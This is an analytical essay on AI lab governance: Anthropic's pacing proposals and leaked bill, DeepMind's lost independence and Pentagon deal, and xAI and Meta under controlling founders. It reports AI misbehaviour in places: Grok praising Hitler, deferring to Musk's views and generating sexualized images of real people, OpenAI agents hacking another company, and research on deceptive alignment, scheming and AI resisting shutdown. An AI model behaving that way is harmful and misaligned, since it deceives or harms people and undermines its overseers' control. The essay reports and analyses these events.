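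Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is much harsher. He compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that dangerous AI is six generations of Claude away, so 14 days for each would add up to 84 days.

### The leaked bill

Besides the proposals in Amodei's public essays, Anthropic had been circulating a confidential AI bill in Congress. Politico published it on 16 October 2026. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, required the government to persuade a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model, and overridden some state laws. Anthropic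 called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Six weeks later Amodei took a stronger line on all three points. He wanted government agencies, or organizations they license, to do the testing. He wanted officials to be able to use a defined administrative procedure to block training as well as release if the risk was unacceptable. He also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and states should be free to go further in most areas.

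The comparison with June is more awkward for him. He had already publicly called for a government power to block models that posed unacceptable risks, and the private draft asked for less. One innocent explanation is that lobbyists draft what they think can pass, and in October the Republicans still controlled Congress and opposed regulation. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections, which made a stronger bill more realistic. Still, the episode is a good reason to give a leader's essays less weight than the text his company shows legislators.

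### Whether the person, the models or the pressure changed

Amodei attributes his change of position to changes in the models. On this account, he has always judged a slowdown by whether researchers could use the extra time well. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the systems of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively. Studying how to control them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can do both, he says, and researchers would learn a great deal from another year or two with them.

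This fits the evidence fairly well. Mythos Preview, the faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face all came after his January essay. As with OpenAI's proposal for limits, rivals' reactions also suggest that events played a part. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September essay.

The test doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the promise in February, however. Its argument was that rivals would carry on, which didn't depend on whether extra time would be useful. The two positions are consistent if Amodei opposes stopping alone and favours slowing together. But in November Anthropic delayed its own work without waiting for anyone. A comfortable lead might explain that, since a company that is ahead can delay a few weeks and stay ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed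 to slow it, and asks why he should be the one to set the pace.

Pressure had also grown. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei used the phrase in his own title and linked to the letter. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) that the company changed its roadmap in October to include a policy framework on the pace of development, due by 15 January 2027. Voters had turned against AI, and the new Congress was likely to regulate it whether or not Anthropic helped.

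Anthropic was a listed company by November, and Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day the essay came out. One morning's trading can have many causes, but the rise weakens any claim that the delay was a great sacrifice.

The models and the pressure together explain the timing of Amodei's shift better than a change of heart does. In November he still believed, as he had at the founding, that AI's benefits were too great to forgo, that authoritarian states must not get there first and that careful people could make the technology safe. Those beliefs explain why he asked for a slower pace when Lifland and others, looking at the same events, asked for a halt.

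### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

A few days before the November essay, an argument broke out about what Anthropic's leaders ultimately want. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) reported that some of the company's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems once they are safe. Critics at other labs called this a slippery slope. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Altman made a similar appeal for human agency.

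Mills collected remarks by Amodei that seem to support the idea. In February 2026, Amodei said that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he imagined AI systems directing scientific research and giving orders to the humans in the laboratory. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from the same year, described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he has also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An old company slide that emerged in litigation described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box", though a slide is poor evidence of what a company plans.

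Anthropic answered that Amodei has often argued for human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026). He said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it.

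The sources for the supposed consensus inside Anthropic are anonymous, and the executives who objected in public run its competitors. Even if the report is accurate, employees may have brought the view with them, since Dean Ball of OpenAI told Mills that it is extremely common among people who work on AI safety. Amodei's distinction covers most of the remarks Mills collected, because a safer driver or a better diagnosis doesn't govern anybody. It fits the economy in his 2024 essay less well, because AI would decide who gets what, which is much of what governments do. But he offered that economy as one possibility and suggested that the AI's choices could derive from human values.

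## Google DeepMind: founders with strong views and an owner above them

Anthropic's leaders could make a safety promise and later withdraw it because they ran the company. DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave up that control in January 2014, when they sold their London lab to Google for about $600 million. They kept their jobs, their prestige and plenty of informal authority, but they now needed Google's consent for any rule that restricted Google. Formal control passed to Google, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold about half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet.

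### What the three founders worried about

In a 2011 interview on the online forum LessWrong, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly designed AI was to cause human extinction, he answered maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The interview is better evidence of his early views than his later recollections are, because DeepMind was then a tiny startup with hardly any reputation to protect.

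Hassabis has been less blunt. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he said he would advise against "moving fast and breaking things" and compared some of his colleagues to experimenters who don't realize they are holding dangerous material. Perrigo (2025) recalls that conversation in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* and again asks him what he fears. Hassabis said he feared that malicious people or states would misuse AI and that people would lose control of systems that act on their own. Like Legg, he thought nobody yet knew how large the second risk was.

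The founders probably didn't get these worries from their main early investor, Peter Thiel. *DeepMind and Google* recounts a 2009 talk in which he said his biggest fear was that the great leap in technology would take too long, not that robots would rise up.

Suleyman's background and concerns were different. He had helped set up a telephone helpline for young Muslims and had worked on human rights policy for the mayor of London. At a conference in 2015 he called talk of existential risk a distraction from the real questions of ethics and safety. Metz and colleagues report that he also gave Google's leaders a presentation that year titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", in which he warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would turn on Google. Page disagreed, believing that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. In 2017 DeepMind opened a research unit on ethics and society, a project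 close to Suleyman's interests.

### What became of the conditions of sale

The founders passed up money to get a ban on military use and an independent AGI board. Neither side has published the agreement, so outsiders depend on the founders' descriptions of it. According to Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Hassabis has said the agreement ruled out any use of DeepMind's technology for "military or intelligence purposes".

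Metz and colleagues report that the board met only once, at the offices of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, where Suleyman gave his presentation. Musk took part, and within months he helped to found OpenAI. A board of outsiders who understand AI well enough to oversee it will often include people with an interest in competing, and the founders seem not to have planned for that.

The military limit had a different weakness. Once Google owned DeepMind, the limit was a company's promise about its own subsidiary, and nobody outside Google could enforce it. The founders would have had to sue their employer to hold it to the promise, and Google could presumably change the terms with the agreement of executives whose salaries it paid.

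### The attempt to become independent

In 2017 the founders tried to break away from Google. Google responded by raising pay for them and their staff, according to Metz and colleagues, and they stayed. OpenAI's founders worried that year about an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, while he was trying to take his lab out of the control of a single company. Independence would also have increased his own power.

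Singh's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (2021) summarizes a Wall Street Journal account of how the years-long negotiations ended. DeepMind's leaders had suggested a partial spinout, or a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. Alphabet called off the talks in April 2021, and an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work instead. Seven years earlier, the lab's oversight board was supposed to be independent of Google.

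Google had strong bargaining power because DeepMind lost money. In 2019 alone, Google wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. A founder in that position has little leverage except researchers' willingness to leave, and the 2017 pay rises had made leaving less attractive.

Hassabis later told his biographer, in remarks that Turner quotes, that he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning that it wouldn't depend on anyone's goodwill. Google would not give him formal control, and he decided instead to build informal authority by earning the trust of its leaders, so that they would include him in discussions when a safety issue came up.

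In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab, which built Gemini, the model behind many of Google's products. The promotion gave Hassabis more influence. But it also made his old condition, a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology, much more expensive for Google to honour, because the ban would now have covered most of the AI that Google had to sell.

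### The research Google went on paying for

Legg's concern about AI escaping control led to research long before Google had a safety framework. In 2017 he co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of simple computer games for testing whether an AI agent does things its designers would object to, such as stopping people from switching it off. The lead author was Jan Leike, who later ran OpenAI's Superalignment team. Legg now leads an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind. The lab said in April 2025 that the council analyses the risks and recommends precautions, which is less power than the founders had wanted for their independent board.

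Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, after OpenAI and Anthropic had published their own safety frameworks, so rivals may have influenced this step more than the founders did. In February 2025 it added advice on protecting models from theft and a procedure for preventing misuse. It also added "deceptive alignment", which Google's *Responsible AI* defines as the risk of an autonomous system deliberately undermining human control. This risk is very close to the second danger Hassabis described to Perrigo.

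The lab continued this work in April 2025 with a 145-page paper on AGI safety that Legg co-wrote. Fortune's *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030* (2025) reported the paper's warning of threats that could permanently destroy humanity. The lab has also written a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that one of its models cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims while evading oversight. Barrett (2026) describes an outside review meant to test that argument and give decision-makers a reason for trust beyond the developer's self-assessment.

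None of this prevents Google from selling Gemini to anyone. The work takes money and researchers' time, but it also helps make a product customers can rely on, so Google had little reason to oppose it.

### The removal of the weapons pledge

Google added the risk of deceptive alignment to its framework and removed its pledge on weapons in the same blog post, on 4 February 2025. Hassabis wrote the post with James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google.

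Google made the pledge in 2018, mainly because employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. In a set of AI principles, the company promised not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist, signed a separate public pledge that year never to support lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision.

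In the 2025 post, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead, and that companies that shared their values should help support national security. Google replaced the two prohibitions with promises to follow "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and to check that benefits substantially outweighed risks. Human Rights Watch (2025) called the change "stark" and predicted a race to the bottom.

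Hassabis gave his reasons a few days later in Paris, in an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that Western democratic values were under threat and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely capable. He said that many companies and countries now had capable models, which made much of the technology a commodity. He also said that he still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though some countries were building them, and that "our values and our intent has not changed".

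The argument from duty does little to explain why Google dropped its ban on weapons. His examples of where Google could help were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and it could have worked on both with the ban in place. Google's 2018 principles had explicitly allowed it to work with the military on cybersecurity.

His point about commodities is stronger, but it applies only to models that are no better than the free ones. If an army can download a decent model for free, Google's refusal to supply a similar one protects hardly anybody. An army that wants Google's best model, though, presumably wants it because it is better. Hassabis also told Axios (2025) in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, yet in the blog post he had used the race as a reason to relax a rule.

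### The Pentagon agreement

The US military was already a large customer when the hardest dispute came. GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service built on Gemini, grew to 1.5 million daily users between December 2025 and June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks too, for any lawful government purpose.

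Google did not publish the contract. The Jerusalem Post covered a press report, which Reuters could not verify, that the two sides agreed the military should not use Gemini for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without "appropriate" human oversight and control. According to the report, they also agreed that Google had no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". So if officers decided that their oversight was appropriate, Google could object but could not stop them. Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* adds that Google must help change the model's safety settings and filters at the government's request.

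Google presents its AI agreement with the Pentagon as ordinary and responsible. A spokesperson called it an extension of a contract from the previous November (The Decoder, *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told staff that the company had worked with defence departments since its earliest days (Value The Markets, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Google told Axios that it remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Critics say the restrictions on these uses are not binding.

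In February, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, although it had already advanced in the contest. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing". The ethics review may well have caused the withdrawal, but by giving a practical reason Google avoided committing itself to refuse similar contests in the future.

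Competition and government pressure explain much of the April agreement. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, notes that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Amodei could choose to refuse and accept the consequences for his company, but Hassabis did not have that authority. Altman did have it at OpenAI and still signed, so a founder's control makes refusal possible but does not guarantee it.

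### The 25-page proposal

Alex Turner, a research scientist on Google DeepMind's safety team, tried to get better terms before Google signed. According to his account in Transformer, a publication about AI policy, he drew up a 25-page proposal with contract language and ways to oversee how the military used the model. He said experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Some fairly junior employees gave it a first review, but the senior staff never got back to him.

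A few weeks later Google signed. Turner found out at 11:45 at night from a group chat, because the company had not announced the deal to its employees. He had also asked Dean over lunch to use Dean's position. Dean had publicly opposed the use of AI for autonomous weapons and had signed a court brief in support of Anthropic. Turner thought Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to resign. Turner left on 9 June 2026.

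He concluded that DeepMind had been a failed experiment in responsible corporate governance. His main argument is that Hassabis's influence within Google is unlikely to achieve anything later if it achieved nothing in this case. He writes that this was perhaps the clearest ethical line there would ever be for Gemini, and the employees who objected did not get one binding provision.

That is a hard question for Hassabis, but Turner couldn't see everything. He admits he is guessing about what Dean did in private, and allows that Hassabis may have averted something worse. The withdrawal from the drone contest also suggests that internal objections sometimes work. But that was a much easier case, because Google gave up a chance at a prize, whereas a refusal in April would have risked its relations with the US government.

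Turner proposes relying less on well-meaning individuals and more on binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually legislation. But DeepMind's founders had a contract in 2014 and it didn't hold, so a contract will help only if somebody outside the company can enforce it.

### Overruled or persuaded

For years, the founders asked Google for independence in several forms, and Google refused. Nothing suggests that they had come to prefer Google's control on its merits, even if Hassabis later adapted to it.

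The military question is less clear. Perrigo asked Hassabis whether he had compromised to get the chance to build AGI. Hassabis said no, and that the world had become much more dangerous. He may mean it. Leaders at other companies had made similar changes a little earlier. OpenAI dropped its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Meta opened its models to US defence agencies that November. They were all probably responding to the same events or the same customers.

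He was also speaking as an executive of the company whose policy he was defending. His claim that "nothing's changed about our principles" is hard to accept because he had just co-written the announcement of new ones. Most likely, he did change his mind about working with the military, and on the narrower question of firm limits he either lost or chose not to fight. Resigning or objecting publicly would have been good evidence that Google had overruled him, but he did neither.

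Research on the risk of AI escaping human control survived because the founders believed in it, hired people to do it and never had to ask Google to turn away a customer for it. Hassabis and Legg had what management researchers call managerial discretion over what the lab studied, but very little over whom Google sold to. The limits on use and the outside oversight, which would both have restricted the owner, are gone.

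Suleyman's concerns had a more mixed fate. DeepMind put him on leave in 2019, and he left Google in 2022. Work on those concerns continued for a while at least, and in December 2021 DeepMind researchers published a catalogue of 21 harms from language models, including discrimination and job losses. But the subject no longer had a founder's support. When Perrigo asked Hassabis in 2025 how society would share the wealth that AI creates, Hassabis replied that he hadn't spent much of his own time on this and probably should. Staff have kept raising present-day harms. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who had worked on routing electricity more efficiently, resigned in October 2026 over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told colleagues she no longer believed that the lab's technology would benefit society on balance. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns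 in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, contrasts her with researchers who have quit because they feared AI would turn on humanity.

### Hassabis without the chief executive's title

When Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president rather than as chief executive. He is based in California and reports directly to Pichai. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google denies that power is shifting to California and says the lab keeps its research autonomy.

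The immediate cause seems to have been commercial. Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates, and engineers blamed the company for neglecting coding while Anthropic and OpenAI pulled ahead. No source suggests that Google moved Hassabis because of his views on safety. But he had the most influence while Google needed him to beat its competitors, and an owner can reconsider how much say a founder has whenever results disappoint.

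Hassabis has argued for a kind of outside control that he never obtained inside Google. In 2026 he proposed a standards body to which frontier labs would submit models for review up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, which collects reactions to the plan, the commentator Eli Tyre asks about a model that a lab never releases and uses only to build stronger ones. The review could miss such a model because it begins with a planned release.

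## xAI and Meta: companies where one person's control is close to complete

Hassabis could not hold Google to his conditions because Google's owners controlled the votes. Elon Musk at xAI and Mark Zuckerberg at Meta each hold a majority of the shareholder votes. If a leader's beliefs about danger set a lab's safety priorities, the effect should be easiest to see at these two companies, especially because the two men have publicly disagreed about AI's dangers. In July 2017 Zuckerberg called doomsday scenarios about AI "pretty irresponsible", and Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited.

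### How the votes add up

Meta has two kinds of share. Class A shares, which anyone can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. According to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), on 1 April 2026 Zuckerberg controlled 341.8 million of the 342.4 million Class B shares, and 0.6 million of the 2,196 million Class A shares. His share of the votes was therefore:

(10 × 341.8 + 0.6) / (10 × 342.4 + 2,196) = 60.8%

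He gets this majority from about 13.5% of the company's stock. The Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order, point out that no shareholder proposal can win unless he votes for it. Proposals on child safety have won up to 60% of the independent vote, according to PRI's *Incorporate Child Safety in Senior Executive Compensation Program at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, but independent shareholders hold only 39.2% of the votes, so this is less than a quarter of the total. Barchart reported that the shareholder proposals failed again in May 2026, including one on the two classes of share. Meta's board had opposed that proposal, arguing that the two-class structure lets managers focus on the long term.

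Musk began with even fewer constraints. Sriram, Mehta and colleagues (2023) reported that a state filing from March 2023 named him as xAI's sole director and the head of his family office as its secretary. xAI bought his social network, X, in March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in June before the company sold shares to the public, put his voting power after the sale at about 82.4%.

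Musk's ten-vote shares also elect most of SpaceX's board, and only a vote of those shares can remove him as chief executive. Fortune (2026) quotes a letter from investors who concluded that "as a mathematical matter" he can lose the job only by voting against himself. Meta's directors could presumably dismiss Zuckerberg, though he could then replace them. According to Webull, Musk says he needs his control for projects that take five to ten years. Meta's board defends Zuckerberg's control in the same way.

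### Musk's theory that a curious machine would spare people

In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking labs to stop training their strongest models for six months. Fortune (2023) quotes its argument that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Musk registered xAI that same month. When he introduced the company in July, he repeated that superintelligence could destroy humanity, according to Information Age. He also said that companies alone should not decide what to do with AI, according to Daily Excelsior's *Musk says AI safety is to develop maximum truth seeking*. Fortune (2023) reported that he justified starting xAI by saying that AGI was "inevitable" and that spectators don't get to decide the outcome. Altman and Amodei had given much the same reason for starting their own labs.

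Musk had the more unusual idea of making AI safe by making it "maximally curious" rather than programming morality into it directly, according to Startups Magazine. He argued that a curious machine would try to understand the universe and would want to keep people because they are an interesting part of it. He had already made this argument on Fox News in April 2023, when he announced a chatbot called "TruthGPT". He compared the machine's attitude toward people to people's attitude toward chimpanzees, which they respect and would not exterminate, according to The Decoder (2023).

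The argument has serious gaps. People who were curious about chimpanzees have locked them in cages and experimented on them, so curiosity doesn't guarantee kindness. A curious machine might decide that a few thousand humans were enough to study, or find a society of other machines more interesting. An AI could also have perfectly accurate beliefs about people and no wish to help them.

The truth-seeking half of the theory is easier to defend. A model that learns to tell its users comfortable falsehoods may also learn to deceive the people supervising it, and an honest model is easier to check. But honesty is only one useful property among several. The company would still need to test whether the model is honest and limit what it can do if it isn't.

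By 2026 Musk was using the chimpanzee comparison to make a gloomier point. In a July interview with The Economist, he said AI would probably be smarter than people in about five years and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten. He explained that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees in charge of humans, and that humans are only slightly evolved chimpanzees. *马斯克最新访谈*, 赵's Chinese account of the interview, reports that he did not dispute his earlier estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of catastrophe. He said he would board a rocket with those odds of exploding. The two uses of the comparison are compatible, but together they show that his theory offers little assurance, because chimpanzees have survived but have no say in what happens to them.

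Musk recorded that interview the day before OpenAI revealed that its models had hacked another company, according to The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026). TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt* reported that at a conference later in the year he answered worries about AI with a joke that everyone was going to die anyway. But he still treats the danger as real, and on 1 December he told the magazine Tablet that the chance of AI destroying humanity was not zero, according to 新浪网's *马斯克：AI失控毁灭人类，可能性并非为零* (2026).

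Musk's fatalism matters more for xAI's priorities than his estimate of the danger. He told The Economist that he couldn't stop AI even if he wanted to. The safety case for holding back a model depends on how much the delay would reduce the risk, not on how large the risk is. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% whatever his company does has no more reason to delay than someone who thinks it is zero. Musk does think companies can reduce the danger together. He proposed that the leading labs meet every week or two to discuss safety, and that rivals get a week or two to examine each other's models, because rivals understand the technology better than officials do and have a commercial motive to find faults. This plan needs the agreement of companies he doesn't control, but he could have tested his own models more thoroughly without their agreement.

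### Who decides what counts as true

A company that trains a model to seek the truth has to decide which answers are true, and at xAI the chief executive, Elon Musk, has publicly done so on a disputed factual claim. In June 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user on X that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk called the answer a "major fail" and "objectively false", accused Grok of repeating what established news organizations said, and wrote that he was working on it.

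In early July xAI changed Grok's instructions. One set told the chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, and another told it to match the tone of the posts it was answering. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had to change the chatbot after these antisemitic posts (Fortune, 2026). It deleted many of them, withdrew the new instructions and apologized, explaining that the faulty code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok copy extremist users. Musk said Grok had been too eager to please.

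The next day xAI released Grok 4. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its opinion on subjects such as Israel and the Palestinians, it sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering. The programmer Simon Willison looked for an instruction to do this in Grok's system prompt, the standing directions a chatbot gets before each conversation, and found none. xAI said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and, since xAI had built it, looked for the views of the company or its owner. If so, Musk influenced what Grok told the public without giving an order.

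Before xAI's chatbot praised Hitler, Musk had publicly demanded a chatbot that was less cautious about offending people, and his staff had tried to provide one. There is no evidence that he asked for praise of Hitler, and xAI plainly regarded it as a disaster.

### The images, and how fast xAI corrected its mistakes

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear nearly undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, which put the responsibility on users.

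xAI first restricted the tool on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the new limits found that it still often complied, even when they told it that the people in the photographs had not agreed.

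| Fault in Grok | Began | What xAI did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations | 14 May 2025 | Reversed a change it called unauthorized and published Grok's instructions | About a day |
| Praised Hitler | Early July 2025 | Deleted posts and withdrew instructions | 16 hours, by xAI's account |
| Looked up Musk's opinions | 9 July 2025 | Told Grok to rely on its own analysis | About six days |
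| Undressed people in photographs | Late December 2025 | Limited the tool, then announced a block | About three weeks |

Outsiders exposed all of these faults after release. Concentrated control should make correction fast, and it probably did in May and July, when Musk had nothing to gain from the faults. The slowest correction limited something he apparently wanted users to be able to do. CNN reported that he had complained to staff about restrictions on Grok's image tool some weeks before the scandal, and that three people who worked on safety had recently left the company. A former employee told The Verge that Musk regarded safety as a form of censorship. This is one anonymous person's account, but it would explain why Musk, who fears human extinction, kept loosening Grok's filters.

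In June, SpaceX told investors in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Grok still offered "Spicy" images and an "Unhinged" voice after the scandal, and that such permissive features raised the risk of exploitative content, lawsuits and investigations. It also listed an Irish inquiry into Grok's use of personal data, including children's, and warned that Apple or Google could remove its apps from their stores. Musk can outvote all other SpaceX shareholders, but he still depends on the app stores and is subject to regulators.

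### A late safety framework

xAI had Dan Hendrycks as an adviser from the start. He directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a well-known statement on extinction risk in 2023. The company also joined other labs in May 2024 in promising to publish a safety framework by the following February. It met that deadline only with a draft, which applied to unspecified future models, and then missed its own deadline in May for a final version. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 without a published safety report. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized this openly, which is rare between competitors.

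xAI published the final framework on 20 August 2025. It covered misuse and loss of control, and for loss of control it relied heavily on MASK, a test that measures how often a model lies under pressure. xAI set the limit for release at a 50% lie rate, and Grok 4 passed with 43%. This limit is oddly generous for a company whose founder thinks truthfulness is what will make AI safe. If he had insisted on applying that theory strictly, xAI would likely have started with a far lower limit.

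### The departure of the eleven co-founders

Musk launched xAI with 11 other founders. Half the founding team had left by 11 February 2026, according to Fortune. Two co-founders remained in mid-March, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) identified them as Manuel Kroiss, who had told people in March that he was leaving, and Ross Nordeen, who left on 27 March. The three accounts are consistent, so Musk was probably the only founder left, although this conclusion ultimately relies on reports about private conversations.

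The departures don't amount to a protest about safety. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would support AI safety research, but others left for reasons ranging from new ventures to illness. Musk explained the departures by saying that xAI "was not built right first time around", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026).

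Musk told OpenAI's founders in 2017 that their ability to leave was their greatest power. The departures from xAI test that claim, since all eleven of his co-founders apparently left and he kept complete control. In February 2026, after two of them resigned in one week, he reorganized the company around four areas that did not include safety, namely the chatbot, coding, video and a software business run by AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he told the remaining staff, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). Unlike the OpenAI staff who threatened to follow Altman out together, people who leave one at a time over two years can inconvenience an owner but can't force him to bargain.

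### Meta's scientist who did not believe in extinction

Yann LeCun was for years Meta's best-known voice on AI. He set up Facebook's AI research laboratory in 2013 and later shared the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing. In 2023 he called the fear that AI would threaten humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He argued that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers would gradually make the machines safe, as they had with jet engines.

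The first argument looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents, which are language models, have planned and carried out a break-in. The second is plausible, but an AI might still resist control because doing so helps it finish an ordinary task. The comparison with jet engines assumes that people will survive the early accidents and learn from them, which those who fear extinction deny.

LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI. In October 2023 he accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of using talk of catastrophe to obtain regulation that would shut out open competitors. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anybody could download and change them. Publishing weights spreads power, but a company can't recall a model from people who have copied it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

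Zuckerberg agreed with LeCun about openness, partly for commercial reasons. In a July 2024 essay he argued that open models were safer because more people could inspect them, and that Meta needed to avoid depending on a rival's closed system, as it had depended on Apple's phones. Meta could give Llama away because its business wasn't selling access to models. The National Legal and Policy Center, a shareholder group, similarly wrote in a proposal in Meta's 2026 proxy statement that Meta used its models to earn more from its social networks.

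### The turn to superintelligence

Llama 4 disappointed users in April 2025. Within months Zuckerberg had spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its 28-year-old founder, Alexandr Wang, to run a new group called Meta Superintelligence Labs. LeCun, who thought language models were a dead end, now reported to Wang, and announced in November that he was leaving to start his own company.

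Wang took catastrophic risk seriously before he joined Meta, where he replaced a leading scientist who had ridiculed it. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They warned that states might lose control of AI that improves itself, and compared the danger to that of nuclear weapons.

Meta's policies then changed as one would expect. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first major model from Wang's group, without publishing the weights, though it said it hoped to open later versions. Meta's safety framework of February 2025 had covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the version that accompanied Muse Spark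 added loss of control.

This sequence suggests that new people brought new priorities, but two other causes could also explain it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. Meta would have had to address that risk whoever ran the lab. Closing the weights also suits a company that has spent heavily to catch up and may want to sell what it builds. Moreover, Zuckerberg was the one with the power to make the change, and he was in charge before and after it. He hired Wang because he already wanted to pursue superintelligence.

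### Meta's chatbot rules for children

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, though it ruled out some explicit descriptions. Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. People who dismiss talk of extinction often say that it distracts from the harm AI does today, and by that reasoning Meta should have been especially careful about present harms.

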